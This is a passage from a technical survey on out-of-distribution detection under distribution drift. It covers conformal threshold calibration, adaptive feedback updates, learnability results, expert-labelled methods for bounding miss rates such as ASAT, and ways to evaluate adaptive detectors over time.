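The ranking argument fails if the detector has already trained on the samples. Wu and colleagues give MOL 100 known-ID samples per step, and its updates raise those samples' scores. A threshold set on the same samples would therefore be too high for new inputs and cause extra false alarms. The builder could adapt on 50 samples and set the threshold on the other 50. The highest expected false-alarm rate below 5% would then be 2/51, or 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

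Mistakes in certification push the threshold the other way. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies calibration sets that mix valid samples with OOD ones, and proposes approximately cleaning them before computing p-values. In the normal example, a large clean sample gives a threshold of 0.355. If 5% of the samples are OOD, the threshold drops to about 0.05, which halves the false-alarm rate to 2.5% but raises the miss rate from 36% to 48%. With 10% contamination, the miss rate is 61%.

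Deleting valid samples during cleaning raises the false-alarm rate. If all 100 samples are valid and the builder deletes the five with the lowest scores as suspicious, the usual rule applied to the remaining 95 sets the threshold at the ninth-lowest of the original scores, and the expected false-alarm rate becomes 8.9%. It is safer to have a second person check samples from the lowest score upwards until k of them are found valid, since samples with higher scores hardly affect the threshold.

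### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

If the ID distribution moves by at most ε in total variation at each step, the earlier bound for frozen detectors implies that an old threshold's expected false-alarm rate rises by at most ε per step. With ε = 0.5%, a rate of 5% could reach 10% after ten steps in the worst case. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, a total variation distance of 0.5% corresponds to a shift of 0.0125 in the mean, and ten such shifts downwards would raise the rate from 5% to only 6.4%.

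ε can refer to the distribution of scores instead of images, which makes a great difference. A faint haze might change every image, so that the old and new images have nothing in common and their total variation distance is 1, while the scores barely move.

An engineer who collects 100 known-ID samples at every step can pool several steps to reduce the sampling error, but the older samples bring in drift. For a target of 5% and ε = 0.5%, the trade-off looks like this, in percentage points:

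| Steps pooled | Samples | Sampling error | Drift error, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 400 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.25 | 2.9 |

The sampling error is one standard deviation, √(0.05 × 0.95 / number of samples). The drift error is ε times the average age of the samples, which is 1.5 steps for a four-step window. The sum of the two errors is smallest for a window of about (σ/ε)^(2/3) steps, where σ is the sampling error from a single step. That is about 3 steps here, and about 12 if drift is ten times slower. In practice ε is unknown, so the engineer has to assume a speed of drift to choose the window.

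The drift column describes the threshold that unlimited samples from each step would produce. For finite samples, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit that also allows older samples to count for less. If sample i has weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, the expected false-alarm rate exceeds its target by at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

If the data are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of sample i and the new input. With equal weights, the drift error is then at most about 1.5 points for four steps and 4.5 for ten, double the figures in the table.

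Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with age. Weights that fall by 40% per step give an average age of 1.5 steps and the precision of 400 equally weighted samples, the same as a four-step window. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of their weighted prediction intervals stayed close to the intended 90%, while that of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below it for a long stretch. But weighting has a drawback even when nothing drifts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that it reduces the effective number of samples, so the realised rate varies more.

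The engineer must also fix the weights in advance. If the weights depend on the data, the distances in the bound have to be conditioned on them, and *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that nobody can compute these conditional distances from a single stream.

Another approach gives more weight to old samples that resemble current inputs. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) finds that this can stop a detector from flagging the most unfamiliar inputs when data are scarce. The weighted p-value includes the new input's own weight, so it can't fall below that weight's share of the total. If 100 samples each have weight 1 and the new input has weight 10, the smallest possible p-value is 10/110, or 9.1%, so a detector with a 5% threshold accepts the input whatever its score. Randomising the p-value restores the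 exact guarantee but makes individual decisions noisy. The paper instead smooths the weighted scores into a continuous curve.

### Correcting the threshold with feedback

All these limits depend on the speed of drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed that dependence by using feedback. They designed their method for predictions, but it also works for false alarms. Let α be the target rate and αₜ the current setting, so that the threshold cuts off a share αₜ of the stored ID scores. For each new valid input, errₜ is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not. The next setting is

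αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, a false alarm lowers the setting by 0.475 percentage points and a correct acceptance raises it by 0.025, so 19 correct acceptances cancel one false alarm.

The setting cannot run away. Below 0 the detector flags nothing, which pushes the setting up again, and above 1 it flags everything, which pushes it down. Since the setting stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1, the errors that move it must nearly balance. After T valid inputs,

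|average false-alarm rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This limit holds for any drift, gradual or abrupt. Starting from α₁ = 5%, it is 191/T, or 19 percentage points after 1,000 inputs and 1.9 after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the limit but makes the threshold change more abruptly. With γ = 0.05, the limit after 1,000 inputs is 2 points, but two false alarms in a row would lower the setting from 5% to below zero, and the detector would then accept every input until the setting recovered.

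The method needs to know errₜ at every step, so someone must continuously certify valid inputs, including some that the detector accepts. Reviewing only flagged inputs is enough for the weaker aim of limiting false alarms as a share of all inputs. If errₜ is 1 only when a reviewer finds that a flagged input is valid, then by the same argument that share stays below α + (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 6.1% after 1,000 inputs with the first settings. But OOD inputs then also raise the setting. A run of 1,000 of them would raise it from 5% to 30%, and when valid inputs returned, many would trigger false alarms.

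*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary conformal one because it covers only the average over the stream. For example, a detector that accepts 950 valid inputs in a row and then flags the next 50 averages a 5% false-alarm rate.

A detector can also get worse while its false-alarm rate stays steady. In the normal example, when only the ID scores fell by 1, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% raised the miss rate from 36% to 74%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports a similar effect for a language model that shortlists answers from ten options. Online conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold as answers arrive, kept the share of shortlists without the right answer near its 10% target, even through a shift that roughly quadrupled that share for a fixed threshold. An operator who watched only that share would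 have seen little sign of the shift. Operators should therefore log the threshold too, because its movement shows how much correction the drift required.

### Why known-ID samples cannot limit misses

Suppose there are a million possible images. One, chosen at random, is OOD, and the rest are valid and equally common. A builder who sees 100 valid images has no reason to suspect any image outside the sample more than another. If the detector accepts 95% of the images outside the sample, it accepts the OOD image with a probability of 95%.

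The same problem arises with any detector that accepts some region of inputs. Every OOD input could fall inside that region, making the miss rate 100%, without changing the known-ID samples. Guaranteeing a limit on the miss rate therefore requires either an assumption about OOD inputs or labelled examples of them, such as the ones Vishwakarma and colleagues obtain from human experts.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out which assumptions are enough. For a detector h, let R_in(h) be its error on ID inputs, R_out(h) its miss rate and π the OOD share. Its overall error is

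R(h) = (1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h)

They call detection learnable if some procedure that sees only ID samples gets as close as desired to the lowest R(h) available, given enough samples, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. This requires that

lowest R(h) = (1 − π) × lowest R_in(h) + π × lowest R_out(h)

In other words, detectors must be able to come arbitrarily close to both minima at once. Overlap between ID and OOD inputs usually makes that impossible. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and OOD inputs from 8 to 18. Accepting everything gives no ID errors and flagging everything gives no misses, so the right-hand side is zero. But a fifth of each group lies between 8 and 10, so if ID and OOD inputs are equally common, every detector has an overall error of at least 10%. Whether it is better to accept or flag inputs in the overlap depends on how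 common OOD inputs are, which can't be estimated from ID samples alone.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for a broad class of detectors with limited flexibility, including typical neural networks, if the number of possible inputs is infinite. If the number is finite, a large enough network makes detection learnable. Digital images are finite in number, but small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10 allow about 10^7398 combinations of pixels. One procedure that works in theory is to accept only images already in the sample. It never misses an OOD image, but it would flag practically every new valid one.

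For bounded inputs and a finite list of possible ID distributions, they show that OOD detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector can come close to the lowest possible error on it and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. A new kind of OOD input can break this condition even if the ID data never change. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extended the theory to the field's usual measures and again found both impossible and learnable cases.

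*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reached more hopeful results by letting the number of samples depend on the ID distribution. The last column shows when a builder can know in advance how many samples are enough.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
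| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and the ID region is convex (no dents or holes) | Not with two or more features | No |
| As above, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | Not with two or more features |

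For the first row, which assumes only separation, they prove that no procedure can guarantee an expected overall error below π(1 − π). If 10% of inputs are OOD (π = 0.1), this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

The procedure in the second row accepts an input if it lies within τ of a known-ID sample. It cannot miss an OOD input, because every OOD input is more than τ away from all of those samples. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of −τ, so the theory supports a method already in use. But the builder cannot verify τ from ID samples, and the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Once drift has moved the valid inputs, OOD inputs may appear close to old samples, so the builder must either discard those samples or assume that OOD inputs will stay away from them too.

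### How fast an adaptive model can recover

The learnability results concern fixed distributions, whereas Zhou and colleagues studied how long a classifier that adapts from unlabelled inputs takes to recover after a shift. They define recovery time as the number of steps until the probability of an excess loss above e stays below δ. They measure the excess against the lowest loss the adaptation method could reach near its starting point, so a model can recover by this definition and still perform poorly.

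Without labels, the method cannot measure its true loss ℓ and must reduce a substitute ψ, such as the entropy of its predictions. Zhou and colleagues assume that the two gradients partly agree:

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ A‖∇ℓ‖² − b

A measures how well they agree, and b allows for a systematic error. If b is zero, any method that learns only from noisy gradients of ψ needs a number of steps at least proportional to

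C / (B A² e)

where B is the batch size and C the correlation factor from the discussion of test streams. Ordinary gradient descent comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. Halving the agreement A quadruples the recovery time, and correlation that makes 100 inputs worth only 20 multiplies it by five. If b is too large compared with e, waiting longer does not guarantee recovery at all.

When shifts are frequent, recovery takes up much of the stream. If a stream of T steps has S shifts and each recovery takes τ steps, the average probability of being outside the tolerance is at most δ + (S + 1)τ/T. With 12 shifts in 1,000 steps, a recovery time of 20 steps and δ = 5%, this bound is 31%.

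Zhou and colleagues also measured the agreement between gradients on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The agreement was positive on all three, and TENT, the entropy-minimising method, improved accuracy for all 15 kinds of corruption. When neighbouring inputs were strongly correlated, the agreement became negative and TENT failed.

None of this covers OOD inputs. Every input in this setting belongs to a known class, so there are no misses to limit. A stream with OOD inputs would also need a new assumption about agreement, because each update would come partly from inputs with no correct class.

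### One stream, two explanations

Balachandran's result that unlabelled data cannot separate drift from new classes has a simple quantitative form. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs starts to receive blurred night-time silhouettes, which make up 10% of its inputs. They could be dogs photographed by a new camera, or foxes whose silhouettes happen to look the same. The unlabelled stream is identical in both cases, so any adaptive detector behaves the same way in both.

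If the detector flags a share f of the silhouettes, its false-alarm rate on them is f in the first world and its miss rate is 1 − f in the second. These rates add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, no matter how long the stream is or how good the network is.

Known-ID samples can settle this question. If the silhouettes are dogs, a random set of 100 valid inputs has only a 0.003% chance of containing none of them, so their absence is strong evidence that the silhouettes are foxes. The samples must be random, because a person who certifies only the images they find easy will leave out the silhouettes whether they are dogs or foxes.

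Even good samples and an unlimited stream do not determine the miss rate. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of valid inputs and 93% of the whole stream. With m as the miss rate,

0.93 = 0.95(1 − π) + πm

At least 2.1% of the inputs must then be OOD. The detector misses 45% of the OOD inputs if their share is 4%, and 75% if their share is 10%. To find the actual share, someone has to look at inputs that the detector accepted.

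## Limiting missed inputs with human labels

Vishwakarma and colleagues designed a system in which an expert inspects some accepted inputs as well as the flagged ones. The operator chooses a limit α for the miss rate, such as 5%, and the system looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the miss rate within that limit, because a lower threshold leaves the expert fewer valid inputs to review. The method works with any score. The expert's labels make it possible to limit misses, which can't be done with ID samples alone.

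### How the threshold comes down

1. The threshold starts above every possible score. The system therefore flags every input, and the expert labels each one as ID or OOD.
2. Once the threshold has fallen, the expert still labels every flagged input, but labels each accepted input only with probability p, which was 20% in the experiments.
3. After each input, the system estimates the miss rate at every candidate threshold and adds a margin for chance error.
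4. It moves to the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most α. If there is none, the expert continues to label everything.

When the expert has labelled an input, the system uses that label instead of the detector's decision. If the detector misses 5% of OOD inputs and the expert labels 20% of those (p = 20%), 4% of OOD inputs go undetected.

The estimate uses the scores of all the OOD inputs that the expert has found:

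estimated miss rate at λ = (1/N) Σ wᵤ · 1[sᵤ > λ]

Here N is the number of OOD inputs so far, and 1[sᵤ > λ] is 1 if input u scores above λ and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵤ is 1 if the system flagged the input and 1/p if the expert found it in the random sample. An accepted OOD input is sampled with probability p, and it counts 1/p times if sampled and zero times if not. On average it therefore counts once, as it would if the expert had labelled everything.

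Suppose the expert has found 190 OOD inputs among the flagged ones and two in a 20% sample of the accepted ones. Each of those two has a weight of five, so the estimate is 10 misses among 200 OOD inputs, or 5%. Without the weights, it would be 2 in 192, or about 1%. The exact value of N is unknown when some accepted inputs are unlabelled, but the sum of the weights, here 190 + 10, estimates it.

### Why the margin must hold at all times

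The margin that Vishwakarma and colleagues derive is

ψ = √( (3c/N) × (2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)) )

where L is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the probability with which the operator allows the guarantee to fail. The factor c allows for the random sampling. It equals 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of the OOD inputs found through sampling. While the expert labels everything, c is 1. Later, at a miss rate of m, it is about 1 + m/p, or 1.25 for m = 5% and p = 20%.

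An ordinary 95% confidence bound would not be enough, because the system checks its estimate after every input. With 100 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 99.4%. Successive checks share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it still grows with time. The system also tends to select thresholds whose miss rates are underestimated, because it always picks the lowest threshold that appears safe. The margin therefore has to cover every threshold at every check. The log L term accounts for the number of thresholds, and the log log term, which grows extremely slowly, accounts for the unlimited number of checks.

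Past thresholds determine which inputs the expert labels, so the labelled data are not independent. Vishwakarma and colleagues show that the accumulated error of the estimate is a martingale, meaning that its next change averages zero whatever has happened so far. They then use a bound that holds for martingales.

Under the resulting theorem, the miss rate has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying below α at all times after an initial period. The theorem applies when inputs are independent and neither the ID nor the OOD distribution changes.

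### What the first usable threshold costs

Vishwakarma and colleagues simulated normally distributed scores, set a 5% limit, and counted the inputs the expert had to label before any threshold qualified. The last column is the product of the first two.

| OOD share | Inputs before the first usable threshold | OOD inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
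| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The system needs about 354 OOD inputs in every case, because the margin depends on how many OOD inputs the expert has seen, not on the number of valid inputs.

The first usable threshold is still much higher than necessary. When 20% of inputs were OOD, the miss rate came within 2.5 percentage points of the 5% limit after about 6,500 inputs and within one point after about 40,000. The second figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 38,000.

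These experiments did not use the proved margin, which is very cautious. They used a formula of the same form with smaller constants:

ψ = 0.5 √( (c/N) × (log log(0.75cN) + log(1/δ)) )

With δ = 0.2, as in the experiments, this margin falls to 5% after about 332 OOD inputs, close to the observed 354. The proved margin, with 1,000 candidate thresholds, would need about 16,600 OOD inputs to fall that far. Collecting them would take about 83,000 inputs in total if 20% of inputs are OOD, and 664,000 if 2.5% are. The theorem's initial period lasts until cN reaches 173 log(8/δ), or 638, so the simulated systems began accepting inputs before the guarantee would have applied.

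Vishwakarma and colleagues chose the smaller constants by simulating coin tosses and keeping the average failure rate below 5% at each number of tosses. This checks each moment separately, but the margin must hold at all moments together. An operator who uses the tuned constants is therefore relying on experiments rather than the theorem. In their tests without drift, the miss rate did stay below 5%, while a version with no margin exceeded that limit.

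### Drift in valid inputs and in OOD inputs

When the ID data drift, the miss rate at a fixed threshold stays the same, but the expert's workload changes. In the earlier example, ID scores follow N(2, 1) and OOD scores follow N(0, 1), so a 5% miss rate requires a threshold of 1.645, which flags 36% of valid inputs. If the ID scores fall by 1, the same threshold flags 74% of them. A change in the share of OOD inputs also leaves the right threshold unchanged, but it affects how quickly the system finds that threshold.

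Drift in the OOD data can push the rate of missed inputs above the limit. If new OOD inputs score higher than the old ones, the estimate of that rate stays too low while old examples dominate it. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore propose a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent OOD inputs that the expert has found.

They tested this by changing the OOD data at input 50,000 of 100,000. In one test, the mean of the simulated OOD scores rose from −6 to −5, with a standard deviation of 4. In another, CIFAR-10 was the ID data, and the OOD images changed from handwritten digits, house numbers and textures to Tiny ImageNet, Places365 and CIFAR-100, which look more like CIFAR-10. The miss rate rose above the limit for a while and then fell back within it. With smaller windows, it recovered sooner, but the threshold had to stay higher because fewer examples mean a wider margin.

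The tuned margin gives the following average delays for the simulated scores at a 20% OOD share. These delays are calculated, not measured, and ignore chance variation.

| Window, in OOD inputs | Margin once the window is full | Miss rate just after the change | Inputs until it is below 5% again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.5 points | 5.9% | 7,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 6.6% | 24,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.9 points | 6.6% | 44,000 |
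| No window | Keeps shrinking | 6.6% | 135,000 |

The first 50,000 inputs include only about 10,000 OOD inputs, so the two larger windows have not yet dropped any of them when the change occurs. Without a window, the system would not recover before the test ended.

The window also needs at least about 332 OOD inputs. With fewer, the tuned margin never falls to 5%, so the expert labels every input indefinitely. Because the window counts only OOD inputs, it can cover a long time when these are rare. If a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and 1% are OOD, a window of 5,000 goes back 50 days.

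Vishwakarma and colleagues add a test for change, which raises an alarm if the estimated miss rate at the current threshold, minus the margin, exceeds α. As described, this test cannot work, because the system has just chosen a threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most α. With a window of 5,000, the estimate is at most 3.5% and must exceed 6.5% to raise an alarm, but one new label moves it by at most 0.1 points. But the researchers report successful detections, so their program probably compares the window with something else. An implementer could test a threshold saved some time earlier, although this would usually fail to detect a rise in the miss rate to 6%.

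After an alarm, the system can continue with its current window, or it can restart by emptying the window and sending every input to the expert again. Restarting ends the violation at once, but the expert must then review every input until about 354 more OOD inputs have been found. In the simulated test, a window of 10,000 was the best compromise for restarting. With a window of 5,000, the system detected the change sooner but never got close to the best threshold, and with no window it detected the change later.

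Slow drift may never trigger an alarm. If the OOD distribution moves steadily by at most 2% in total variation over the length of a window, the estimate lags behind the true miss rate by at most about one percentage point, because the average example is half a window old. An operator who trusts that drift stays within this bound can lower α by one percentage point to compensate.

### Relearning the score as well

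If ID and OOD scores overlap heavily, a strict limit on misses forces the system to flag many valid inputs, even with the best threshold. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025; revised 2026) also uses the expert's labels to improve the score.

ASAT begins with an existing score, such as energy or nearest neighbour. Each time the expert has found enough new OOD inputs (100 at first, up to 1,000 later), it trains a small network on the classifier's feature vectors to minimise

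false-alarm rate + 1.5 × miss rate

ASAT measures the false-alarm rate on ID data stored before deployment and the miss rate on the OOD inputs that the expert has found. It uses smooth approximations of both rates so that gradient descent can work. Training also produces a threshold, but the miss rate at that threshold may exceed the limit, so ASAT discards it and finds another using the weighted estimate and a margin. ASAT switches to the new score only if doing so lets it accept clearly more of the stored ID data.

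Setting a threshold on data used to train the score is risky, as it is with known-ID samples. If the network memorises 500 OOD inputs and gives each a very low score, its estimated miss rate on them is zero, even if it would miss 30% of new ones. The proof therefore covers a version of ASAT that estimates the new score's miss rate only on data collected after training. The old score and threshold stay in use until the new score has a usable threshold. The margin must also cover every score the system deploys, so the k-th score may fail with a probability of only δ/(2k²), and these probabilities add up to less than δ.

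This safe version is slow to reach its first usable threshold. In a simulation with ASAT's tuned margin, which is wider than the earlier one, it took 2,534 inputs at a 20% OOD share, or about 507 OOD inputs. Each relearned score would need a similar number of new inputs. The experiments instead reused all past data and deployed new scores immediately. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly test the proof, and they leave open why reusing the data worked so well.

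ASAT worked well when the OOD data stayed the same. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it kept the miss rate below 5%. When it started from the energy score, it eventually accepted over 40% more valid inputs than a system that adapted only the threshold, though it was slower at first because its margin was wider. An ordinary classifier trained on the expert's labels to separate ID from OOD inputs exceeded the 5% limit, which suggests that the threshold procedure is necessary even with a learned score.

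Missed inputs temporarily exceeded the limit when the OOD data changed to inputs that were harder to recognise, such as from digits and textures to photographs, but not when the change was reversed. After a change from Places365 to CIFAR-100, ASAT at first exceeded the limit by more than the threshold-only system did, because it had specialised in the old OOD images. It then recovered and again accepted more valid inputs than the threshold-only system.

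The published curves probably understate these violations, because Yamada and colleagues averaged the miss rate over the latest 50,000 inputs, which they describe as a more optimistic measure. If the miss rate were 30% for 5,000 inputs after a change and 4% the rest of the time, this average would peak at only 6.6%.

### When the expert is wrong or the valid inputs change

Both methods assume that the expert is always right, but mistakes in either direction can do a lot of damage. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the expert wrongly labels 1% of the 9,900 valid ones as OOD, the system has 199 supposed OOD inputs, of which 99 are valid and mostly have high scores. To keep the estimated miss rate at 5%, the system can accept at most nine of the 199, so it has to flag at least 90 of the 99 valid ones. The threshold that does this also flags about 90% of all valid inputs, which makes the detector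 useless even though it stays within the limit on misses.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the expert fails to recognise 100 of 1,000 OOD inputs, the ones with the highest scores. The 5% limit on misses then applies only to the other 900, so the system can miss 45 of them. It also misses the unrecognised 100, so the true miss rate can reach 14.5%. Having two experts independently label a random sample of the inputs would give some idea of how often they disagree, but would not reveal the mistakes they share.

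Yamada and colleagues tested ASAT only on semantic shift. Covariate shift in valid inputs would not invalidate its miss-rate estimate, which uses only OOD inputs, but it would make the stored ID data unreliable for estimating current false alarms. ASAT could then adopt a score that accepts the old valid inputs and flags the new ones. An obvious remedy would be to add inputs that the expert has recently confirmed as ID to the stored data, with weights for the accepted ones, but ASAT does not do this.

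*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* addresses both kinds of shift. Its method selects a small, informative part of the unlabelled data for people to label, then uses the labels to train the classifier and the detector. This selection uses labels efficiently for training, but it can't replace the random sample for estimating the miss rate, because an unbiased estimate requires every accepted input to have a known, positive chance of review.

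### Labels per day

With T inputs a day, an OOD share of π, a false-alarm rate of a and a miss rate of m, the expert labels

F + p(T − F), where F = T(π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a)

F is the number of flagged inputs. The table applies this to 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are OOD, and assumes a miss rate of 5%. The weak score, from the earlier example, flags 36% of valid inputs at that miss rate. The strong score has a mean of 4 for ID inputs instead of 2, and flags 0.9% of valid inputs. The last column assumes 30 seconds per label.

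| Situation | Flagged | Sampled from accepted | Labels per day | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first usable threshold | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 83 |
| Weak score, p = 20% | 3,659 | 1,268 | 4,927 | 41 |
| Weak score, p = 5% | 3,659 | 317 | 3,976 | 33 |
| Strong score, p = 20% | 184 | 1,963 | 2,147 | 18 |
| Strong score, p = 5% | 184 | 491 | 675 | 6 |

The first phase lasts about three and a half days and takes 35,400 labels, or 295 hours of work. After that, if the score is weak, people spend most of their time labeling false alarms, so improving the score saves more work than sampling less. With a strong score, almost all the work is labeling random samples.

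Lowering p from 20% to 5% raises the factor c from 1.25 to 2, so the system needs 60% more OOD inputs for the same margin. The system also takes longer to notice new kinds of OOD input that score above the threshold, because only the random sample can reveal them. If ten arrive each day, the expert finds two a day at p = 20% and one every two days at p = 5%. In ASAT's simulation, where 20% of inputs were OOD, reducing p from 40% to 5% cut the labels for 100,000 inputs from 59,535 to 36,235, while the share of valid inputs accepted fell by less than one percentage point.

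A stricter limit requires far more OOD inputs, with the number growing roughly with 1/α². In the same simulation, the system found its first usable threshold after 672 inputs with a 10% limit, 2,534 with a 5% limit and 66,004 with a 1% limit. Even after 100,000 inputs, the system with the 1% limit accepted only half of the valid ones.

The method is most practical where experts already examine every input. A hospital that receives 200 brain scans a day, 10% of them showing conditions the classifier was not trained on, would have its first usable threshold after about 18 days, without extra work for the radiologists. With the strong score and p = 20%, they would eventually need to check about 57 scans a day instead of 200. A photo service that receives a million images a day, one in 10,000 of them OOD, would need about 3.5 million labels to set its first usable threshold.

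## Measuring detectors over time and comparing them fairly

A detector that adapts during use keeps changing, so testing it produces a series of results instead of a single score. The tester needs several measurements at every step, because one can stay steady while another gets much worse.

### What to measure at each step

| Measurement | What it can reveal that the others hide |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at the threshold in force | Needless reviews of valid inputs, even when ID and OOD scores are well separated |
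| Miss rate at the threshold in force | OOD inputs getting through while false alarms fall |
| AUROC | Whether a better threshold could remove the errors, or the scores overlap too much |
| Classifier accuracy on accepted ID inputs | Wrong labels that reach the user although detection is good |
| Delay before recovery | A long failure after a change, which an average dilutes |
| Error rates when an old condition returns | Damage from adapting to other conditions |
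| Labels used | The human work behind a better result |
| Computing time | Decisions that come too late, and inputs handled by an outdated version |

The threshold in force is the one the detector used when the input arrived. FPR95 instead resets the threshold at each step, which hides errors that users experienced.

False-alarm and miss rates should be reported separately, because a detector's total error rate also depends on the share of inputs that are OOD. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks an outlier detector's total error rate, which combines false alarms and misses, on streams including one where the OOD share rises in steps from 0 to 100%. If a detector had a constant 5% false-alarm rate and a constant 36% miss rate, its total error would rise from 5% to 36% over such a stream. At an OOD share of 1%, a detector that accepted every input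 would have a total error of only 1%.

Accuracy on the in-distribution (ID) inputs that a detector accepts can rise just because it flags more inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 ID inputs correctly. If the detector flags 100 of them, including 60 with wrong labels, accuracy on the rest is 84%. If it flags 500, including 180 with wrong labels, accuracy on the rest is 96%, but half the ID inputs need human review.

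Delay before recovery is the number of inputs between a change and the point where both error rates return to their limits and stay there for, say, three steps. Some runs never recover. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) faced a similar problem in *OOD-RL-Bench*, where they measured the delay from a fault to a detector's first alarm on a simulated lunar lander. If no alarm came, they recorded the last time step. Averaging such values can mislead. If 15 of 20 runs recover after 200 inputs and five have still not recovered when the stream ends at 3,000, the mean is 900, which is not close to the value for any run. Reporting the median, 200, and the five failures is clearer.

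An old condition may have to return many times before a method's accuracy visibly falls. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared two visits to the same corruption, 160 batches apart. On noisy images, the accuracy of TENT, the entropy-minimising method, rose from 74.4% to 76.4%. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) repeated a cycle of four image styles 20 times. The accuracy of ETA, a related method, fell from 41.2% on the first visit to 34.2% on the last. The two results don't conflict, because the methods and images differ, but a test with only one return could have missed ETA's decline.

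Computing time includes training, any updates during use, and running both the main network and the detector. On the rotated digits, MOL took 15,100 seconds to train, excluding its updates during use, compared with 3,400 for LogitNorm. Lee and colleagues report that DART adds 0.29 billion operations per batch and stores 0.04 megabytes. Their timings start after the main network has run, so the total response time also includes the time that network takes.

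### Scoring before learning

The tester must score the detector on each input before it learns from that input, because otherwise a detector that merely memorised its inputs would look perfect. Labels often arrive late, and *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) gives the rule that the prediction made when the input arrived is the one that counts, even if other labels have since improved the model. If an image arrives at noon and an expert labels it at three o'clock, the tester scores the noon prediction.

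Wu and colleagues adapted MOL to each rotation and then tested it on images with that rotation. The result for 126° therefore leaves out MOL's performance while it collects samples and while it updates. Scoring the probe set immediately before and after each update would cover both periods.

TINS is a harder case because it may learn a negative label from an image and then score that image again. The second score is a legitimate decision because TINS uses no true label. The tester should still record both scores, since only the first shows what TINS learned from earlier inputs.

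### What MOL's averages leave out

The published results for rotated digits show how much variation a mean can obscure. The photographs are greyscale CIFAR-10 images and the letters come from notMNIST. All figures are percentages.

| Rotation | MOL FPR95, photographs | MOL AUROC, photographs | MOL FPR95, letters | Frozen energy FPR95, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 4.9 | 99.3 | 21.7 | 4.0 |
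| 126° | 4.7 | 99.3 | 19.1 | 4.1 |
| 132° | 5.0 | 99.2 | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| 138° | 5.7 | 99.1 | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| 144° | 6.4 | 99.0 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| 150° | 7.7 | 98.9 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| 156° | 9.7 | 98.9 | 11.2 | 18.1 |
| 162° | 11.9 | 98.7 | 9.2 | 23.1 |
| 168° | 16.9 | 98.5 | 10.3 | 27.1 |
| 174° | 19.3 | 98.5 | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 98.9 | 13.9 | 12.6 |

MOL's mean FPR95 on photographs is 9.2%, but it reaches 19.3% by the last step, about four times its starting value. If the limit were 10%, the mean would be acceptable even though MOL exceeds the limit at each of the last three steps. The decline is easy to miss from AUROC, which falls by only 0.8 points. Meanwhile, the classifier's accuracy rises from 25% to 42%, so anyone watching only accuracy would think the system was improving.

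On letters, the trend is the opposite, with a fall from 21.7% to 9.8%. Averaging the two OOD sets gives 13.3% at the first step and 14.5% at the last, which makes the detector look almost stable.

The mean also doesn't show when MOL was worth using. Frozen energy missed slightly fewer photographs than MOL at each of the first five steps. After that, MOL did better, by as much as 11 points at 162°.

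These series cannot fully explain MOL's rising miss rate, because the angle and the number of updates increase together. Frozen energy also got much worse without any updates, so the angle probably explains much of the rise. Running the rotations in reverse would test this. If the updates were the cause, misses would still rise towards the end of the stream, when the angle is back at 120°.

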